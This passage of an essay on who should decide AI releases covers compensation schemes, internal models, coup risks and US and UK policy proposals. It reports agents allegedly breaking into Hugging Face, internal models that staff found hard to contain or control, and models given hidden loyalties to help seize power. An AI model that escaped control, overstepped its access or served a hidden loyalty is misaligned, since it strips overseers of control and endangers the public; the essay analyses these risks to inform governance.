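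This reasoning becomes weaker as a company gets closer to a windfall. If the chance of one rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises tenfold. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it joined the stock market in November 2026. This valuation shows that investors expect very large profits, and they would now notice a promise to give some away. It would not trigger the Clause, which depends on actual profits.

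Companies would also pay very little under the Clause until their profits became enormous. If world product is about $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. One that earned $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, or about 48 cents for each person on Earth. Poor people need help well before that point, so the Clause cannot replace patches or subsidised access.

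O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But a company can sign the Clause without waiting for legislation, and the money can go abroad, whereas governments usually spend taxes at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the Clause as a middle way because ordinary taxes might not be enough if a few companies make most of the profits. It also argues for sharing those profits because AI learned from centuries of human work, which would mean that a company owes people something even if its model endangers nobody.

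Sharing profits does not give anyone a dangerous capability, and a company that expects a share of a rival's profits may race less recklessly. But if only careful companies sign the Windfall Clause, investors may prefer companies that have not signed. A signatory could also use accounting tricks to move its profits out of reach, or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think good drafting and monitoring would prevent some of this, but admit that the Clause alone could not stop a company determined to break its promise.

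Another weakness of the Clause is that a company pays only after it succeeds. If the company causes a catastrophe, or takes risks for years and never makes a fortune, the people it endangered get nothing under the Clause.

### Whether compensation becomes a licence to impose risk

A developer could use any of these remedies as an excuse to release a dangerous model. In the earlier example, the compensation for a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everybody was ten cents per person, or $800 million in total. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from the release could pay that, keep $200 million and say that it had treated everyone fairly, even though the people it paid never had a chance to refuse. Even if they were given a choice, poor people might accept a bad bargain because they need the money.

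The price would depend on a risk estimate that the company has a strong incentive to keep low. If the true risk were one in 100,000, the company would owe $80 billion but would have paid only 1% of that. Free accounts and donations are even easier to misuse, because a company can advertise them without estimating the risk.

The best reply is that compensation should come in addition to a limit on risk. A developer should first decide whether the release is safe enough without counting anything it plans to give away, then reduce the remaining risk as far as it reasonably can, and only then work out what it owes. Under this rule, no compensation can make an unacceptable release acceptable. Refusing to compensate people like the farmer for the remaining risk would not make them safer.

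The form of the payment also matters. Ten cents each will not help anybody survive a pandemic, but $800 million spent on clinics, disease surveillance and software repairs in poor countries might save many lives, even if the company had underestimated the risk. That is a good reason to pay early and to spend the money on things that make people less vulnerable.

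## Deciding who makes the decision

The girl in Azerbaijan could receive a generous payment for the risk she bears and still have no say in whether the next model is released. Nobody can get the consent of eight billion people, so someone has to decide for everybody. The company that trained the model usually decides now, but a government, a court, an international body or the public might have a better claim to do so.

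### Why wide access does not give people a say

Companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they make it easier to use. *Democratising AI* separates four meanings of the word:

| Meaning | What more people get |
|---|---|
| Use | The ability to use AI systems |
| Development | A chance to build, adapt or study them |
| Profits | A share of the money AI companies make |
| Governance | Influence over decisions about use, development and profits |

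A company can let more people use, develop and profit from its AI models without giving up any control over its decisions. When Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, people everywhere could use and adapt the model. Emad Mostaque, then the company's head, defended the release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Stability AI was itself unelected, and a woman whose face someone later put into a fake sexual image had no say in the release.

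The public might choose less access. A tool that designs medicines directly helps fairly few researchers, but other people could use it to design poisons. Voters could decide to license those researchers and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. *Democratising AI* puts governance ahead of the other three meanings of democratisation because wide access is only desirable if the people it affects want it.

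This is a good argument within one country, but democratic control by the country where a company is based does not make a release fair to people elsewhere. A majority can vote to keep a benefit for itself. American voters, for example, might support a rule that gave American hospitals a model first and Kenyan hospitals nothing.

*Democratising AI* also says the aim is legitimacy, not agreement. A decision is legitimate if people, including those who wanted a different result, accept that the process was fair and well considered.

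### Comparing the possible decision-makers

No candidate does well on every test:

| Decision-maker | Knowledge of the model | Speed | Accountable to | Who gets a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The most | Hours or days | Its board and investors | Whoever it chooses to consult |
| National government | Depends on its testers and the company's cooperation | Days in an emergency, years for a law | Voters and courts | Mostly its own citizens |
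| Court | What the two sides present | Usually months or years | Higher courts | People with a right to sue |
| International body | Depends on its experts | Usually years | Member governments | People whose governments take part |
| Citizen panel | What experts teach its members | Weeks or months | Whoever set it up | A sample of everyone, if it recruits worldwide |

The company knows more than outsiders do, but this advantage is easy to overstate. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against five AI companies allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company also has the most to gain from a release. *Democratising AI* compares AI developers with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and warns that fierce competition could push developers into similarly rash decisions.

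Governments can act quickly, as the US government did in June when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. But it published no details of its reasons, and the people it shut out could not vote against it.

Splitting the work among these bodies would probably be better than giving all of it to one. The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. Specialists can test whether a model exceeds that limit, and a government or court can stop a company that ignores their findings. An international body would need to make sure that the interests of people outside the company's home country are also considered.

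### Models that stay inside companies

Internal use is the hardest case because outsiders may not know a model exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described internal tests in which models were difficult or impossible to contain or control.

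Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People have also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. One version of this idea would keep the models inside the companies but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The company also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

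The sources are anonymous, and the article does not say what share of employees agree with them. Several also fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety, which an outsider cannot easily check. But Anthropic's reply and the Hugging Face break-in both support the main point about internal use.

Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but it also gives people inside the company an advantage that can grow. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Companies also use such models to build their successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

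Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival, and an internal model lets it do 18 months of research in a year. If the rival has no such help, the lead grows to 12 months after one year and 18 months after two. If both companies could use the model equally well, the lead would stay at six months, but both would advance faster and have less time for safety work. Rivals probably have strong internal models of their own, so the leading companies may stay close together, but everyone else would still fall further behind them.

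### How a few people could use AI to seize power

The most detailed research on this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They note that anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

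Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that remains hidden after governments and armies adopt it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

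Withholding a model worsens the danger of exclusive access. A company might keep a model internal because it could help terrorists, and thereby leave a handful of executives as the only people who can use it. A wide release could instead worsen the danger of secret loyalties by spreading a compromised model into many more institutions.

The argument is theoretical. Nobody has taken over a country this way, and much depends on how soon AI can replace soldiers and officials and whether rival groups have similar models. Still, the argument is more specific than a general worry about powerful companies, and it leads to things to check, such as who can instruct an internal model and whether anyone reviews the records.

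The best argument for concentrating power, from Bostrom and colleagues, is that one strong actor could stabilise the world, for example by stopping anyone about to use a cheap doomsday weapon. But the surveillance and interception this requires would be just as useful to a dictator. Anyone who favours this approach needs a way to remove the actor if it abuses its position, and removing it becomes harder as its advantage over others grows.

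Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules against using AI to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing strong capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. This sharing doesn't require publishing a dangerous model's weights, which would be a terrible remedy. For example, a company could let government testers and independent auditors examine an internal model without giving it to the public.

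### What current proposals would change

American lawmakers, companies and campaigners have all proposed ways to take some release decisions away from companies, and the UK wants an international agreement:

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Who else has a formal role | Countries without leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators who report to the department | None |
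| Sanders and Casar bill | A new federal department | A board of AI experts | Possible partners in later agreements |
| Lawsuit against five companies | A California judge | The four groups that sued | None |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Governments and independent experts | Some have a seat in the talks |

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

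Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

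The word "imminent" is a serious weakness when a company wants to publish a model's weights. Suppose the model would help a group build a biological weapon, but the work would take a year. On the day of the release, a judge might reasonably find that the attack was not imminent. By the time the attack became imminent, no court could recall the model. The listed causes also leave out a company's or government's own use of a model to seize power.

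Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of failing to block it.

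Considering users is fair, since they would lose something useful. The court would also have to consider the danger when deciding whether the risk met the threshold, but after that the instructions would favour release. Someone who might die in an attack but never uses the model would depend on the Commerce Department to represent them, and could not appeal if it stayed silent.

A good reason to involve a court is that a judge could protect companies and their users from an arbitrary or politically motivated order. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of the June order. The draft could keep the court's protection and still let the government delay an irreversible release for a few weeks while the court hears the case.

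Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it includes standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that without them, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. However, Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

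Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so residents of California or New York could no longer try to get a model suspended that way.

Anthropic has since backed away from parts of the draft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 7 December he wrote that the provisions overriding state law were too broad and that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard. The Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) lists measures he says Anthropic will support instead, including compulsory tests and audits, giving evaluators access similar to that of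 employees, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and the power to block unsafe releases.

These measures would give outsiders much better information about internal models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, so Congress may not adopt them.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would give the government much more power. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist.

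The bill covers development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. The bill would also shift the burden of proof, because a company would need permission to go ahead and the government would not have to prove an imminent danger.

However, the definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include a system that can match human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that models already on sale can do this. Whoever interpreted that phrase could end up deciding whether millions of people kept tools they use every day.

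A board of AI experts would advise the department. Their advice would help it judge how dangerous a model is, but an expert in machine learning has no special authority to say how much danger a farmer in Malawi should accept. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Foreign governments could influence an agreement they negotiated, but they would have to accept an American decision on export controls.

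*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

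### Lawsuits for and against slowing down

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). An order against development would cover internal models as well as public ones.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These are striking admissions, but a chief executive's guess is weak evidence of the true probability and doesn't help a judge decide which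 models are dangerous.

The choice of law affects who can complain. To sue under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter the practice, which may help the four groups. The girl in Azerbaijan, who would also die in an extinction, has lost no money and would probably not qualify.

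In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). One court may therefore have to decide whether the companies conspired to slow down while another decides whether they are moving too fast. Neither court has to consider people in other countries who might need a better model or die because of one.

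An order would also apply only to the companies in the case. Chinese developers could carry on, so a judge who ignored them might reduce the total risk by much less than the plaintiffs hope.

### The Manchester Compact and countries without AI companies

Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that countries outside the United States and China have little say in how people build, test and govern AI.

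The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers inform governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
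- AI serves the public, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal does not yet specify who could stop a release or what would happen to a country that ignored the agreement. Telling the public about a risk also does not give people the power to refuse it. But incident reports and independent checks could cover internal models, which countries without an AI company cannot examine today.

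Brazil, India and Indonesia would have a seat in the talks, but Azerbaijan would not. Malawi would have to rely on the African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023. Burnham's offer to share the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute with other countries may help them sooner, by enabling them to test models themselves instead of having to accept the companies' descriptions.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That order is risky because an agreement among so many countries could take years, and according to Faisal, the AI Security Institute told Burnham in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Britain could require incident reports from companies that operate there while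 the talks continue.

### Asking the public

Polls suggest many Americans want more caution. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never create it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The 64% combines people who would accept a safe system with people who want a permanent ban. "Proven safe" is also an easy condition to support when the question leaves out the harms of delay. Somebody with a serious illness might answer differently if asked to choose between a 0.1% risk this year and a 0.05% risk in five years. The survey is good evidence against a race, but it is not enough for a developer to decide what to do with a particular model, and it left out 96% of the world's population.

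Members of citizen panels can ask harder questions because they have time to learn. *Democratising AI* recommends choosing members by lottery, with enough people from each part of the population, and letting them question experts before they decide. Open consultations are cheaper but mostly attract people who already care about the subject.

AI companies have tried something similar:

| Test | Participants | Question |
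|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Which rules should an AI chatbot follow? |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How should AI chatbots give advice and interact with people? |

In an Anthropic experiment, Americans proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting rules. It did about as well on language and mathematics as a model trained on the company's own rules, and showed less bias on a standard test. So the public can help shape a model without making it less useful.

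Both tests covered how a model should behave, but not whether a company should release one or who should get it first. A company also gives up less power when it lets people choose how a chatbot behaves than when it lets them stop a product. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites the criticism that schemes for public participation offer little chance to challenge the AI industry's power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes such experiments as first steps and proposes "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has gone beyond them.

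A worldwide panel would look very different from the staff of an AI company. If its 500 members represented the world's population proportionally, about 95 would come from Africa and 20 from the United States. Azerbaijan would have a slightly less than even chance of having a member. The panel's votes would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to tell strong support from strong opposition.

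Such a panel would be too slow to approve every model, and its members could not safely read instructions for making a weapon. But it could meet once a year to recommend how much catastrophic risk is acceptable and which groups should get early access. Whoever wrote its briefing materials would have a lot of influence, so critics of the companies and supporters of wider access should both help write them.

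### Minimum conditions for a legitimate decision

Whoever decides should publish the reasons, including an estimate of the risk, who would benefit and who would go without, and why the developer rejected other forms of release. The developer can leave out details that would help an attacker. If it keeps a model internal, it should also explain why and say roughly what the model can do, who may use it and for what. Otherwise the public may learn about the most powerful models only from leaks and accidents.

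Someone outside the company should review those reasons, with enough access to find mistakes. Amodei proposes giving evaluators access like an employee's, which is a good standard. Companies should not choose their own evaluators, because that gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. A public body could assign them and bill the company. The evaluator should also be able to delay publishing the weights until a regulator or court has looked at a serious objection.

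People who would be left out need representatives in the process, including some from other countries. A single foreign adviser without a vote would have very little influence, so representatives should vote on acceptable risk and fair access, though not on technical matters such as whether a test was accurate. A representative of small hospitals could also ask why none of them is on the early-access list, and the developer should have to answer in writing.

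A decision to keep a model internal needs a review date, just as a decision to restrict access does. A review every 90 days would often be reasonable, or sooner if a rival publishes a similar model or somebody finds a serious flaw.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it should complete the outside review and hear the representatives first. A pause is much easier to undo, so a company that suddenly discovers a model is dangerous should be able to stop the release at once and explain its decision within a few days.
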